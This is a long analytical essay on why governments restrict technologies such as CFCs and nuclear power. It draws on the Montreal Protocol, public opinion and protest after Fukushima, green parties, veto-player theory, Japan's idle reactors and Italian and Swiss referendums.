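In *The interest-based explanation of international environmental policy* (1994), Detlef Sprinz and Tapani Vaahtoranta included the cost of alternatives in a general model that predicts which governments will support strict international rules on pollution. The model's two factors are how vulnerable a country is to the damage and how much it would have to spend on reducing the pollution (its abatement cost) as a share of national income. Rating each factor as high or low gives four types of state.

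| | Low vulnerability | High vulnerability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low abatement cost | Bystander | Pusher |
| High abatement cost | Dragger | Intermediate |

Pushers are countries that demand strict rules because pollution harms them and they can reduce it cheaply. Draggers resist because pollution does them little harm and would be expensive to reduce. Bystanders also suffer little harm but could reduce pollution cheaply, while intermediates are badly affected but would find it expensive to reduce. A better substitute makes pollution cheaper to reduce, so it can turn an intermediate into a pusher and a dragger into a bystander.

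The model's best example is the treaty that protects the ozone layer, which shields people from ultraviolet radiation. In 1974 two chemists suggested that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were destroying this layer. They cooled refrigerators, propelled aerosol sprays and cleaned electronic parts, and CFCs were hard to replace because they were neither flammable nor toxic. The American company DuPont had nearly a quarter of the world's capacity to make them.

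*There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) describes how DuPont first fought restrictions on CFCs and then asked for them. In the 1970s a company spokesman warned that industries connected with CFCs contributed $8 billion a year to the American economy and employed 200,000 people. DuPont later said that it expected any ozone loss to be gradual, so there was time to finish the research before regulating.

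Aerosol sprays were the easiest use of CFCs to give up. Johnson Wax, a large consumer products company, announced in 1975 that it would stop putting CFCs in its sprays. Other companies followed, and federal agencies then moved to phase out non-essential aerosol uses. For refrigeration, DuPont's scientists had identified possible replacements by the late 1970s, but all of them were too toxic or too expensive. The company stopped funding the research in the early 1980s because customers would not buy a more expensive chemical while cheap CFCs were still on sale. In the model's terms, the United States had a low abatement cost for sprays and a high one for refrigerators, and it restricted only the sprays.

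In 1985, British scientists discovered a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, which existing models had not predicted. The discovery affected politics much as a shared disaster does, although there had been no accident. In September 1986, DuPont announced its support for international limits on CFCs. A year later, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required CFC production to fall by half by 2000. DuPont announced in March 1988 that it would stop making CFCs, and in 1990 governments agreed to phase them out completely.

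Maxwell and Briscoe attribute DuPont's change of position largely to money. CFCs had become a poor business because there were too many factories and prices were low. DuPont expected the replacements to sell for five to ten times as much, and it expected few competitors because they were difficult to make. Refrigerator manufacturers could accept the higher price because the chemical was a small part of their costs. But the replacements would have a market only if governments restricted CFCs. Maxwell and Briscoe call this kind of alliance between environmentalists and companies a coalition of "the green and the greedy".

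DuPont's executives said they had followed the science. One told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects during the week in 1988 when the company decided to stop production. New evidence of ozone loss over the northern hemisphere had just come out, so the timing fits his account. Maxwell and Briscoe reply that the important commercial decision dated from 1986. But DuPont's scientists had concluded that year that rising production would cause significant ozone loss, so the science and the business case supported the same decision.

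A manufacturer's response to a restriction may depend on who would sell the substitute. Airbus would have sold the substitute for Boeing's aircraft, but DuPont expected to sell the substitute for CFCs itself. Governments could also end up favoring their own companies' substitutes. *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (Falkner 2005) describes how DuPont backed a group of replacements that still did some damage to the ozone layer, while its British rival ICI moved faster to a group that did none. European governments other than France then pushed for an earlier end to the more damaging group, although the United States had been the main supporter of a broad treaty in the early and mid-1980s.

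A later review, *National Self-interest* (Sprinz and Vaahtoranta, 2002), reports that the model was largely right about ozone, but that for acid rain it correctly identified only the pushers. The review also describes a test on climate policy by Ian Rowlands, in which 11 of 24 countries behaved as predicted. Guessing at random among the three responses he considered would have got about eight right.

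Sprinz and Vaahtoranta designed the model for treaties, but it can also be applied to Fukushima. France had little exposure to earthquakes and no quick replacement for its reactors, so it should have been a dragger, and it did keep its reactors. Germany had little exposure and fairly good alternatives, so it should have been a bystander, but it closed eight reactors within months. The model would fit Germany if it counted the danger that Germans perceived, and Sprinz and Vaahtoranta accept that perceptions matter. But then the substitutes only explain why Germany was able to act on public opinion.

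### When opponents create the substitute

If a country that restricts a technology has good alternatives to it, they may exist because of the people who wanted the restriction. German wind power is partly an example. In 1990, parliament required utilities to buy electricity from small producers at 90% of the retail price. The Greens supported the law, but so did the larger parties, and its main purpose was to help the owners of small hydroelectric plants. According to Cherp and colleagues, wind power then unexpectedly grew about a hundredfold in a decade.

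Wind still supplied only about 1% of Germany's electricity in 1999, so it could not have replaced the reactors, but by then it had a lobby. Jewell writes that in the early 2000s the wind industry generated less than a tenth as much electricity as the nuclear industry but employed more people. When utilities attacked the 1990 law, turbine owners and manufacturers joined the new government in defending it, and in 2000 parliament replaced it with a stronger law that guaranteed prices for 20 years. By then the government wanted to close the reactors and was deliberately paying for an alternative.

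An anti-nuclear movement can produce both wind turbines and phase-out laws, so counting the two will make substitutes appear to cause more restrictions than they do. Coal reserves and a connected grid are better evidence because protest movements didn't create them. Germany had both, and coal and imports replaced most of the lost nuclear power after 2011, so its substitutes probably made the closures easier.

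Restrictions can also create substitutes. When DuPont announced in 1988 that it would phase out CFCs, company officials said replacements for the main uses were at least five years away, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry*. In *Induced innovation and international environmental agreements*, Dugoua (2025) disputes the common story that governments could agree on the Montreal Protocol because alternatives were readily available. In an earlier version of the paper, Dugoua compared CFC substitutes with chemicals that had similar uses but no connection with ozone. After the treaty, patents on the substitutes rose by 400% and scientific articles about them by 500%, relative to the comparison group.

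This can be reconciled with Maxwell and Briscoe's account. DuPont knew of promising chemicals before the treaty, but it could not yet make them on a commercial scale and had little reason to learn how. The electronics industry switched to cleaning circuit boards with water-based solutions, or stopped cleaning them, without waiting for DuPont's replacement. A government may therefore overestimate the cost of a restriction if it considers only the alternatives already on sale.

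Counting on this every time would be risky, because governments have often funded alternatives that did not come into wide use. Japan supported solar power for four decades and led the world in the technology, but until recently it had installed very little. Germany's own research on wind power in the 1970s and 1980s produced no commercially viable turbine, and its wind boom of the 1990s began with Danish turbines.

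## Public opinion, protest movements and green parties

Coal and a connected grid made it easier for Germany to close its reactors, but there also had to be people who wanted them closed. The countries where support for nuclear power fell furthest after Fukushima are mostly not the ones that restricted it. This suggests that governments were not simply doing what frightened voters wanted.

### How far opinion moved

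WIN-Gallup International ran the widest survey, in 47 countries, between 21 March and 10 April 2011. Interviewers asked people whether they favoured nuclear energy as one way of supplying the world's electricity, and what they had thought before the earthquake. Latré, Perko and Thijssen (2017) analysed the answers of 23,331 people in 41 countries in *Public opinion change after the Fukushima nuclear accident*, excluding Japan because the accident happened there. Support fell from 51%, as people recalled their views before the earthquake, to 46.5% after it.

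Even that modest fall may be an overestimate. Most countries had no recent, comparable survey from before the accident, so the figure for earlier support relies on people's memories. Interviewers also mentioned the accident before asking people to recall their earlier opinion, and Latré and colleagues expect that this exaggerated the change.

Individual countries varied widely around this average. Support fell by 1 point in Colombia, 12 in South Korea, 14 in China, 15 in Bangladesh and 19 in Iraq, and did not fall in Spain. Attempts to explain these differences by national conditions have had little success. *Effect of the Fukushima nuclear disaster on global public acceptance* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2013) used the same poll as Latré and colleagues but reached different conclusions.

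| National condition | Kim and colleagues | Latré and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Distance from Fukushima | Support fell more in distant countries | Support fell more in nearby countries |
| Share of electricity from nuclear power | Support fell slightly less where the share was high | No effect |
| Press freedom | Support fell more where the press was less free | No effect overall |
| New reactors under construction | Not tested | Support fell more where a country was building |

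Some of the disagreement is about statistics. People in the same country tend to have similar opinions, so 23,000 respondents in 41 countries provide much weaker evidence about countries than 23,000 independent observations would. Latré and colleagues adjusted for this similarity but could not tell whether the earlier study had. The choice of countries also mattered. The earlier study included Morocco, where support rose by 20% after the accident, but left out Germany, whose response most needs explaining.

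The newer results also depend on a few countries. The effect of distance disappears when China, Hong Kong, South Korea and Vietnam are excluded, and the effect of new construction disappears when China and Russia are excluded. *The Fukushima accident and public perceptions about nuclear power around the globe* reports a further check that used polls from 1996 to 2016 in at least 23 countries instead of people's memories. Apart from a country's dependence on nuclear power, the conditions that Kim and colleagues had used explained little in that check.

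### Why a fall in support is not enough

After the Fukushima accident, support for nuclear power fell sharply in Russia and China, but neither government abandoned its plans, though China paused approvals for a while. South Korea kept its plan to expand. In the United States, the share of people who wanted more nuclear plants dropped from 57% in 2008 to 43% after the accident, according to CBS News polls cited in *The Shelf life of a Socio-Technical Disaster*, a University of Toronto working paper (Hoffman and Durlak, 2016). The US government responded only by tightening its safety rules.

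A large fall in support can still leave a majority in favour. Before the accident, 87% of South Koreans and 84% of Chinese respondents supported nuclear energy. Subtracting the falls leaves about 75% and 70%, which most governments would be happy with. The level of support after a disaster is therefore probably a better guide to policy than the change. Latré and colleagues also found that national conditions explain the level much better than the change. But the level alone is not enough to predict policy, because the American government approved new reactors when most people no longer wanted them.

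New opponents of a technology may also be less useful to a campaign than long-standing ones. In May 2011, the polling company Ipsos MORI asked opponents of nuclear energy in 24 countries whether Fukushima had led them to oppose it. NucNet's *Public opinion influenced by Fukushima Daiichi says global survey* reports that 66% of South Korean opponents said it had, compared with 16% in Poland and 10% in Sweden. Most South Korean opponents were therefore new, and few of them can have belonged to an anti-nuclear group before the accident.

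People who turn against a technology after a disaster may not stay opposed. Franchino, a political scientist at the University of Milan, studied eleven Eurobarometer surveys from 1978 to 2008, covering more than 100,000 Europeans. The share who thought nuclear energy unacceptably risky rose after Three Mile Island and again after Chernobyl, then fell over the next 20 years. In some countries it returned to its earlier level within five years of Chernobyl. In countries with nuclear power, accidents mostly changed the minds of people in the political centre, while people on the left and right kept their views.

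Anti-nuclear opinion on the French left was unusually unstable, so a French government could reasonably hope to wait for the anger to pass. In Belgium, Germany and Italy, people on the left and right disagreed even more strongly if they lived near a nuclear plant. Franchino suggests that this may be why those countries' policies have reversed so often.

### Where protest grew

If public opinion alone does not change policy, campaigners may be able to use it to force politicians to respond. In *The effects of the Fukushima disaster on nuclear energy debates and policies*, Bernardi, Morales and colleagues (2017) examined when this happens. They compared 12 established democracies from March 2011 to March 2013, using national news agency reports, opinion surveys, newspaper editorials, and databases of laws and parliamentary activity.

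Bernardi and colleagues draw two hypotheses from their comparison of these 12 countries. The first is that a disaster is more likely to change policy when intense protest matches public opinion and has the backing of major political allies. The second is that intense protest is more likely when campaigners can connect the disaster to an existing argument about the technology and can use organisations they already have. Other researchers would need to test both hypotheses on different countries, because the cases used to form them cannot also confirm them.

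The Chernobyl accident in 1986 gives some independent support. In *The Political Construction of the Nuclear Energy Issue*, Koopmans and Duyvendak (1995) counted anti-nuclear protests in West Germany, France, the Netherlands and Switzerland, using one national newspaper in each country. People in all four countries learned of the accident at about the same time, and nobody could see or feel the radiation. But official advice differed at the Rhine bridge between Kehl and Strasbourg, where German officials told children not to play on the grass and French officials said that lettuces very similar to those on the German side were harmless.

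Protest surged in West Germany after the Chernobyl accident. Switzerland had a few mass demonstrations, France had slightly more protests but no significant increase in participation, and protest in the Netherlands did not change. The German movement was already fighting a nuclear fuel reprocessing plant at Wackersdorf in Bavaria, and 80,000 people had demonstrated against it less than a month before the accident. Campaigners had an organisation, a public that knew the issue and a building site to march to. The French movement had shrunk to almost nothing, and the Dutch one had largely stopped mobilising after it failed to close the country's two reactors in 1981.

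Government concessions also kept protest down. With an election approaching, the Dutch government quickly postponed its decision on two new reactors, and only a few dozen people came to the rallies that followed. The Swiss government postponed its most controversial reactor that October, which prevented a further revival of protest there. Counting demonstrations can therefore understate a movement's strength when the government gave way early. Despite the low turnout at the Dutch rallies, 1987 survey figures show that opponents of nuclear power well outnumbered supporters in the Netherlands.

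East Asia after Fukushima fits the two hypotheses less well. Kim and Chung compared Japan, Taiwan and South Korea, and found that conflict between activists and supporters of nuclear power increased in all three. Policy changed most in Taiwan, then in Japan, and least in South Korea. They attribute this order to the complexity of the interests behind nuclear power and to whether the dispute became a national political issue or stayed local. People in Taiwan had demonstrated regularly against nuclear power since 1989, and more than 200,000 joined a demonstration in March 2013. But the 2013 demonstration cannot have caused the government's phase-out plan, which dates from November 2011.

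According to Niggemeier's *Sayōnara Nukes* (2015), broad public protest against nuclear power was new in Japan after the 2011 Fukushima accident. Earlier opponents had mostly fought individual sites. A disaster at home can apparently produce a national movement where little of one existed before, so Japan is a poor guide to countries where the accident did not happen. The new movement had trouble making its gains last, and by 2014 the government was planning for nuclear power again.

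### Why similar movements had different effects

Large demonstrations do not always change policy. Kitschelt (1986), in *Political Opportunity Structures and Political Protest*, compared the anti-nuclear movements of France, Sweden, the United States and West Germany, which had similar goals but achieved very different results. He sought to explain the difference by each state's "political opportunity structure", the conditions outside a movement that help or hinder it, such as whether political parties will listen to it.

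Kitschelt's account depends on two features of a state. One is how open it is to new demands, through its parties, its parliament and its dealings with interest groups. The other is how well it can carry out its policies, which depends on how centralised the government is, how much control it has over industry and how easily courts can interfere.

| | Government can carry out its policies easily | Government has trouble carrying out its policies |
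| --- | --- | --- |
| Open to new demands | Sweden | United States |
| Closed to new demands | France | West Germany |

Swedish anti-nuclear campaigners could work through the parties, and a government they persuaded could act. American campaigners also got a hearing, but power was so divided that they were better at delaying reactors than at changing national policy. The French government excluded its opponents from policymaking and built the reactors. West Germany also excluded opponents, but they could still obstruct construction through the courts and in the states.

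Germany's closed political system helps explain why the country ended up with such a strong green party, since people whom the established parties ignore have a reason to start their own. Schreurs (2014), in *The Ethics of Nuclear Energy*, writes that the use of force against protesters and the determination to build reactors over local objections helped give rise to the German Greens. Once the Greens were in parliament, the system was no longer so closed. Movements can change the institutions they face, so Kitschelt's categories describe Germany in the 1970s and early 1980s better than in 2011.

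A movement's success also depends on what it asks for. In *Explaining the Political Outcomes of Social Movements*, Kolb studied 18 OECD countries in the period before Chernobyl and found that a movement's effect on nuclear programmes depended on whether its goals were achievable, on public opinion, on conflict within the elite and on political institutions. The political conditions that mattered differed by goal. The Dutch movement was very successful at stopping new reactors but could not close the two that were already running. A freeze on new building and a phase-out may need different amounts of political support, even when the same people demand both.

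### How green parties get what they want

A green party can influence nuclear policy without governing if a larger party fears losing votes to it. It can also demand a restriction as a condition of joining a coalition. The German Greens have done both.

The German Greens first entered the federal parliament in 1983, with nuclear power as one of their main issues. The Social Democrats were divided on nuclear power, but in 1984 they opposed the Wackersdorf plant. A few months after Chernobyl, their party congress called for an end to nuclear power within ten years. Schreurs treats this as one of the accident's most important effects in Germany, because the Social Democrats were the country's second-largest party. Competition from the Greens probably encouraged the change, though this is hard to prove. The accident itself may have persuaded many Social Democrats, and Cherp and colleagues would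 add that the party also wanted to protect coal miners' interests.

In 1998, Germany's Social Democrats and Greens won enough seats to govern together. One of their first decisions was to end nuclear power. They had to negotiate the terms with the industry, which obtained about 20 more years for its newest plants. The resulting 2002 law phased out nuclear power slowly, but it gave later campaigners something to defend. When Chancellor Angela Merkel's government extended the reactors' lives in 2010, hundreds of thousands of people protested in cities across Germany.

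After Fukushima, the German Greens were in opposition and could influence policy only by threatening to take votes from other parties. Merkel's Christian Democrats faced a difficult state election in Baden-Württemberg two weeks later. Hoffman and Durlak think it highly likely that she returned to the phase-out partly to take away the Greens' best issue. In June, parliament passed the phase-out by 513 votes to 79, a majority that required the votes of the parties that had extended the reactors' lives the year before.

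Green parties elsewhere have been in government and still failed to stop nuclear projects. Finland's Greens left a governing coalition in 2002 after parliament approved a new reactor, and left another in 2014 over plans for a further one. Neither departure stopped the project at the time, because their coalition partners wanted nuclear power and could govern without them.

French Greens governed with the Socialists from 1997 to 2002 and again from 2012 to 2014. The two parties' agreement before the 2012 election included a 50% target for nuclear power, which parliament later made law but which did not last. The target was a real concession from the Socialists, who had betrayed the anti-nuclear movement before. They had supported the movement while in opposition in the 1970s, but after taking office in 1981 they continued their conservative predecessors' nuclear programme almost unchanged,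 as Koopmans and Duyvendak describe.

By 1998 the larger party in the German coalition also wanted to end nuclear power, which was not the case in Finland. The Greens could insist on doing it soon and make it hard for their partner to lose interest. This fits the hypothesis that a movement needs major political allies, and suggests that a small green party in a coalition may not be enough by itself.

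### Making a distant accident seem close

Campaigners and officials also argue about whether a foreign disaster is relevant at home. Hoffman and Durlak read safety reports, policy documents and official testimony from the United States, France and Germany to see how each country explained Fukushima.

American officials mostly described the earthquake and tsunami as extraordinary and unlikely to happen in the United States. A task force at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission concluded that a similar sequence of events was unlikely there and that reactors could safely keep running. It also found that the commission's approach to severe accidents was incomplete and that many plants had no clearly defined guide for managing one. Anyone wanting to emphasise the similarities with Japan could have cited those findings.

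French officials likewise blamed "extreme natural hazards". They admitted that nobody could design a plant for every possible event, and proposed a "hardened safety core", meaning extra protection for the equipment needed in an emergency. These explanations resemble the defences Downer collected, in which experts treat an accident as foreign or as a fault they are already fixing. Protests in France drew about 1,000 to 5,000 people each, and the mainstream press largely ignored them.

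German officials began in the same way. Merkel told reporters that Germany's plants were safe and did not face such an earthquake or tidal wave. Germany's Reactor Safety Commission later found the plants much safer than the Japanese ones and recommended no major change of policy. Engineers' reports therefore do not seem to explain why the three countries responded differently.

The day after the earthquake, the German Green leaders Claudia Roth and Cem Özdemir said that nuclear power was uncontrollable "even in a high-tech country like Japan". That day, 12 March, about 60,000 people formed a human chain some 45 kilometres long from the Neckarwestheim nuclear plant to Stuttgart. Organisers had planned it well before the accident, and a newly frightened public without an existing movement could not have arranged such a protest so quickly. Within three days, Merkel had suspended the oldest reactors.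 She now argued that if a highly developed country like Japan could not prevent such an accident, Germany had to respond too.

The press helped connect the Fukushima accident to domestic nuclear plants. A study by Kepplinger and Lemke, cited by Hoffman and Durlak, covered newspapers from 28 February to 10 April 2011. It found 211 German articles that related the accident to German plants, but only 50 French articles that related it to French ones. The protests may have caused this difference by giving German journalists more domestic events to write about, or the coverage may have helped cause the protests.

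Hoffman and Durlak also credit Germany's cultural and political ties with Japan, which go back to the nineteenth century. This is the weakest part of their explanation. The United States has had close ties with Japan since occupying it after the Second World War, but those ties did not make Fukushima seem more relevant to American officials. A French campaigner could also have pointed out just as easily that Japan was a rich country with good engineers.

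Hoffman and Durlak attach more importance to the ethics commission that Merkel's government appointed to consider Germany's energy future. Its members asked whether the country should accept the risk of nuclear power, whereas the safety commission had asked how well the plants would withstand particular events. The ethics commission acknowledged that only people's perception of the risk had changed since Fukushima, not the risk itself, and recommended a complete exit. Supporters of nuclear power complained that the government had set up the commission to justify a decision it had already made. Hoffman and Durlak think this complaint is partly right. The commission may have made the change in policy easier to defend, but the first closures came before it reported.

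### Are movements only a symptom?

One objection is that this evidence doesn't show that movements cause restrictions. Movements may flourish where the nuclear industry is already weak or where institutions give protesters a chance, and those conditions might lead to restrictions anyway. Koopmans and Duyvendak provide some of the best evidence for this objection, although they accept that movements matter. They compared public opinion in eight countries with how much of each country's 1974 nuclear power plan had been carried out by 1988.

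| Country | Opponents' lead over supporters, 1978 | Opponents' lead, 1987 | Planned nuclear share of electricity, 1974 | Share of the plan carried out by 1988 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Belgium | 12 points | 6 points | 50% | 132% |
| France | 2 | −3 | 68% | 103% |
| Switzerland | −2 | 10 | 44% | 84% |
| West Germany | 11 | 19 | 47% | 72% |
| Britain | −32 | 1 | 43% | 44% |
| Netherlands | 26 | 27 | 43% | 11% |
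| Italy | −24 | 46 | 43% | 0% |
| Denmark | −3 | 49 | 23% | 0% |

(The Swiss opinion figures come from referendums in 1979 and 1990.)

In 1978, more people opposed nuclear power than supported it in France and Belgium, while supporters outnumbered opponents in Italy and Denmark. Yet France and Belgium built more of their planned reactors than Italy and Denmark did, the opposite of what public opinion would have predicted. Koopmans and Duyvendak conclude that opinion followed the anti-nuclear movements' success. People who saw no chance of stopping nuclear power gradually stopped thinking of it as a problem, while people whose governments abandoned it took this as evidence that it was dangerous.

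The table doesn't quite prove this, because it has only two opinion figures for each country, one from before Chernobyl and one from after. Italians may have turned against nuclear power after the accident but before their last reactors closed. Still, the figures are evidence against treating public opinion as an independent cause that only needs a disaster to trigger it.

The fate of European nuclear plans after 1974 counts against the idea that a weak industry explains everything. That year, Britain, Italy, the Netherlands, Switzerland and West Germany all planned to get between 43% and 47% of their electricity from nuclear power. By 1988, the share of those plans they had carried out ranged from none to 84%. Some of the industries weakened after 1974, and in several countries protest was one of the reasons. West German protesters began occupying the site of a planned reactor at Wyhl in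 1975, when the country's nuclear industry was still expanding, and eventually stopped the project. But protest does not explain every cutback. Britain's programme shrank mainly because of the industry's own problems, and its anti-nuclear movement was very weak.

Open institutions cannot be the whole explanation either. In the 1970s, the French anti-nuclear movement mobilised more people than any other in Europe, and French protesters helped Germans occupy the Wyhl site. By the end of the 1980s, German activists dominated the few remaining protests against reactors on the French side of the border. France's constitution and centralised state had hardly changed in between, but the Socialists, the movement's most important ally, had come to power and broken their promise.

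A movement's strength therefore depends partly on older conditions, and partly on what its allies do and whether it has won anything recently. Moderate success seems to help most. Among the four countries with protest counts, participation from 1975 to 1989 was highest in West Germany (about 26,000 people per million inhabitants) and Switzerland (24,000). It was lower in the Netherlands (15,000), where the movement had already won most of what it could, and in France (9,000), where it had lost. German campaigners in 2011 were in a similar position to before Chernobyl. They had won a phase-out and seen a government weaken it, and they still had 17 reactors to close.

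## Who can block a decision, and what happens if nobody decides

In most democracies, several people or bodies must agree before a decision like closing those 17 reactors takes effect. In Germany, a government order shut the oldest reactors within days, and parliament made the closures permanent that summer. Japan never passed a law closing its reactors, but they stayed off for years because operators could not get all of the several approvals needed to restart them.

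### Veto points and veto players

*Institutions, Veto Points, and Policy Results* (Immergut, 1990) uses veto points, the stages at which a policy can fail, to explain why doctors in Sweden, France and Switzerland had such different success in resisting national health insurance. Politicians in all three countries proposed similar reforms, and leading private doctors objected. By 1970, Sweden had introduced national insurance, controlled doctors' fees and put hospital doctors on salaries. France had introduced insurance and fee controls, and Switzerland had failed to introduce national insurance.

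The strength of the medical profession does not explain these results. Sweden had the fewest doctors for its population, and well over 90% of them belonged to a single association, which should have put them in a good position to bargain, but they lost the most. Immergut's explanation is that they had no stage at which they could overturn the government's decision, because the governing Social Democrats had majorities in both houses of parliament. French governments of the time had no stable majority, so doctors could lobby members of parliament. Swiss opponents could force a referendum on a law that parliament had already passed. She concludes that there are "veto points within political systems and not veto groups within societies".

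If she is right, an industry's influence depends on more than the size of its stake. Two nuclear industries with the same money and number of employees could differ greatly in influence if only one has allies who control a stage where a restriction can fail.

A veto player is a person, party or body whose agreement is needed to change policy. *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (Tsebelis 2000) compares Greece, where parliament alone can change a law, with the United States, where the House, the Senate and the president normally all have to agree. In a coalition government, each party usually counts as a veto player. Tsebelis predicts that policy is harder to change when there are more veto players and when their preferences are further apart. An earlier paper, *Decision Making in Political Systems* (1995), also predicts that change is harder when each player is united internally, because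 a divided party or chamber offers more possible majorities.

Some evidence supports the prediction. In a study of European labour law, Tsebelis found fewer significant laws where there were more veto players. He also points to the European Union, where by custom any government could once block a decision. After the Single European Act of 1987 allowed decisions by a large majority, governments adopted hundreds of laws and completed the single market within five years. This example is less convincing because the governments that signed the act presumably wanted the single market already.

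### A worked example

Suppose a country's policy on a technology can fall anywhere from 0, a complete ban, to 10, no limits. Current policy is 8. Three veto players must agree to any change, and their ideal policies are 3, 6 and 9. Each accepts a new policy only if it is closer to their ideal than the current one.

The player at 6 is two steps from current policy, which is at 8, and accepts anything between 4 and 8. The player at 3 accepts anything below 8. But the player at 9 is one step from current policy and accepts nothing below 8. No new policy is acceptable to all three, so policy stays at 8, although two of the three want tighter limits.

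Now suppose a disaster frightens the most permissive player, whose ideal moves from 9 to 7. This player will accept anything between 6 and 8, and so will the other two. The country can tighten its rules a little, but it still cannot come close to a ban.

In the last case, the third player is back at 9, but the outcome if nobody decides is 0 instead of 8, because the technology's licence is about to expire.

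| Default | Player at 3 accepts | Player at 6 accepts | Third player accepts | What can pass |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | Below 8 | 4 to 8 | 8 to 10 (ideal 9) | Nothing |
| 8, after the disaster | Below 8 | 4 to 8 | 6 to 8 (ideal 7) | 6 to 8 |
| 0, because the licence lapses | 0 to 6 | Anything above 0 | Anything above 0 (ideal 9) | 0 to 6 |

With a default of 0, the three players can agree on anything between 0 and 6. Their opinions are the same as in the first case, but every possible outcome is now stricter than the old policy. The player at 9 could previously refuse any restriction and keep the technology running. Refusing now would mean a ban, which the player at 3 minds least, so that player is in the best position to hold out.

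Veto points make it harder to change the default, whether that is restriction or continued use. A country with many veto points will therefore be slow to restrict a technology only if the technology carries on when nobody acts.

The outcome also depends on who writes the proposal. In the last case, the player at 3 would propose 3, and the others would accept it because they like a ban less. The player at 9 would propose something just under 6. Tsebelis calls the proposer's advantage agenda control, and argues that it usually belongs to the government in parliamentary systems and to the legislature in presidential ones.

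Belgium's response to Fukushima shows how much the default can matter. Because the 2003 phase-out law was still in force, ministers could tighten policy by not acting on their promise to extend three reactors' lives. Taiwan's plan to close its reactors after 40 years was similar, because it mostly meant letting their licences run out.

The example leaves out bargaining. A veto player who dislikes a policy may accept it in return for money or help with something else. Such deals were common in Japanese nuclear politics.

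### Japan's idle reactors

*Veto Players, Nuclear Energy, and Nonproliferation* (Hymans 2011) traces a steady increase in the number of people and bodies that could block Japanese nuclear policy. In the 1950s and 1960s, these were the prime minister, the Atomic Energy Commission and private industry. The trade ministry became a fourth in the late 1970s, when it took over licensing new plants after a radiation leak on a nuclear-powered ship.

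By the mid-1990s the governors of Japan's prefectures, its regional governments, had joined them. A plant cannot operate without a safety agreement between the company and the governor, and overriding a governor's refusal would take a new national law. From the 1970s governors used this power to obtain billions of yen from companies and the central government. After Chernobyl and several smaller accidents in Japan, many decided that no payment was large enough. Hymans considers local opposition a key reason Japan had only about half as many plants in 2000 as forecasters in the 1970s had expected.

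Before 2011, these local vetoes mainly stopped new plants, since a plant that was already running usually kept running. But Japanese reactors have to stop for inspection roughly every 13 months. After the accident, reactors that stopped for these inspections were not restarted, and by May 2012 none was running. Existing reactors now stayed off by default, although nobody had voted for that change. The government got two reactors at Ōi restarted in July 2012 to avoid summer power shortages, but they stopped again in September 2013. The accident thus led to the loss or shutdown of all Japan's nuclear capacity (Duffield 2015, *Japanese Energy Policy after Fukushima Daiichi*).

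According to *Nuclear Policy and Regulation in Japan after Fukushima* (Vivoda and Graetz, 2015), an operator that wanted to restart a reactor first needed the new Nuclear Regulation Authority to find that the reactor met safety standards completed in July 2013. The operator then had to win the support of local communities, which gave local governments an effective veto. In a January 2013 survey, only 54% of the 135 mayors near nuclear plants said they would accept a restart.

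Creating an independent regulator gave Japan another veto player, and a more stubborn one than the government had probably hoped for. Many observers had expected it to be a weak obstacle. It took 460 of its 480 staff from the agencies it replaced, and its chairman had led an academic society that promoted nuclear energy. He said in July 2013 that inspections would take about six months, but by November the authority was saying it had no fixed schedule, even though Prime Minister Shinzo Abe's government wanted the reactors restarted.

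Courts could also temporarily stop a reactor that had every other approval. In March 2016, a district court in Otsu ordered a halt to two reactors at the Takahama plant, one of which was running. The plaintiffs lived in the neighbouring prefecture, whose governor had no formal say over the plant. A higher court lifted the order a year later. In December 2017, the Hiroshima High Court stopped a reactor at Ikata because of the risk from a volcano, and another panel of the same court reversed that decision in 2018.

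The governors' vetoes lasted longer. The regulator cleared two reactors at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa in Niigata, the country's largest nuclear plant, in December 2017, but the governor did not agree to a restart until November 2025. The regulator also contributed to this delay by barring the plant from operating for more than two years over security failings.

Opponents of nuclear power could not get a final decision either. In September 2012, Japan's cabinet appeared to endorse a phase-out by the late 2030s. The three largest business associations issued a joint statement against it, and the cabinet backed down the next day, according to Vivoda and Graetz. Takao reports that a new cabinet under Abe formally abandoned the phase-out strategy on 11 April 2014. Neither the roughly 70% of the public who wanted a permanent shutdown nor the business leaders complaining about the cost of imported fuel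 could get the policy they wanted.

This makes Japan hard to classify. In *What Role for Nuclear Power in Japan's Future?*, Hobson (2013) saw more continuity than change in Japanese politics after the disaster. That fairly describes official policy, but not the situation of utilities whose reactors sat idle. Hymans wrote in 2011 that so many veto players made it very hard to imagine Japan leaving nuclear energy altogether. He was right that Japan would not formally decide to leave, but the same veto players kept nuclear electricity close to zero for several years.

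### Referendums in Italy and Switzerland

A referendum can take a decision away from the usual veto players. Tsebelis argues that the outcome then depends on where the public stands and who chooses the question. In Italy, 500,000 voters or five regional councils can demand a vote on repealing all or part of a law, even if parliament objects. The result counts only if more than half of the electorate takes part. In Switzerland, campaigners can collect signatures to propose a constitutional change or to force a vote on a law that parliament has passed. Neither kind of vote requires a minimum turnout.

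| Vote | Question | Turnout | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Italy, November 1987 | Repeal three legal provisions that supported nuclear power | About 65% | 72% to 81% for repeal |
| Italy, June 2011 | Repeal the law allowing a return to nuclear power | About 55% | 94% for repeal |
| Switzerland, November 2016 | Limit reactors to 45 years of operation | About 45% | 54% against |
| Switzerland, May 2017 | Approve an energy law that bans new reactors | Just over 42% | 58% in favour |

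In 1987, Italians voted to repeal three provisions on nuclear power. One let the national government choose a site for a plant when local authorities would not agree to one, so its repeal gave those authorities something close to a veto. Another provided payments to towns that accepted plants, which had been the usual way of buying their agreement. The third allowed the state electricity company to join nuclear projects abroad. Although voters were not asked whether to close the country's reactors, the government treated the results as a rejection of nuclear power in general and closed the last two for good in 1990.

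Campaigners had collected the signatures for Italy's 2011 nuclear referendum in 2010, and the Constitutional Court had approved the question in January 2011, before the Fukushima accident. After the accident, Prime Minister Silvio Berlusconi's government suspended its nuclear plans and had parliament repeal much of the law, which would have left nothing to vote on. Berlusconi said openly that a referendum held so soon after the accident would rule out nuclear power for many years. The Court of Cassation, the country's highest ordinary court, decided that the remaining text still allowed a return to nuclear power and let the vote go ahead.

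The 94% result makes Italians look more united than they were. When a repeal requires a minimum turnout, its opponents do better to stay at home than to vote against it. Before 2011, low turnout had defeated every Italian repeal referendum since 1997. About half of all registered voters supported the 2011 repeal, which was enough to bind a government that had a majority in parliament and wanted to build reactors.

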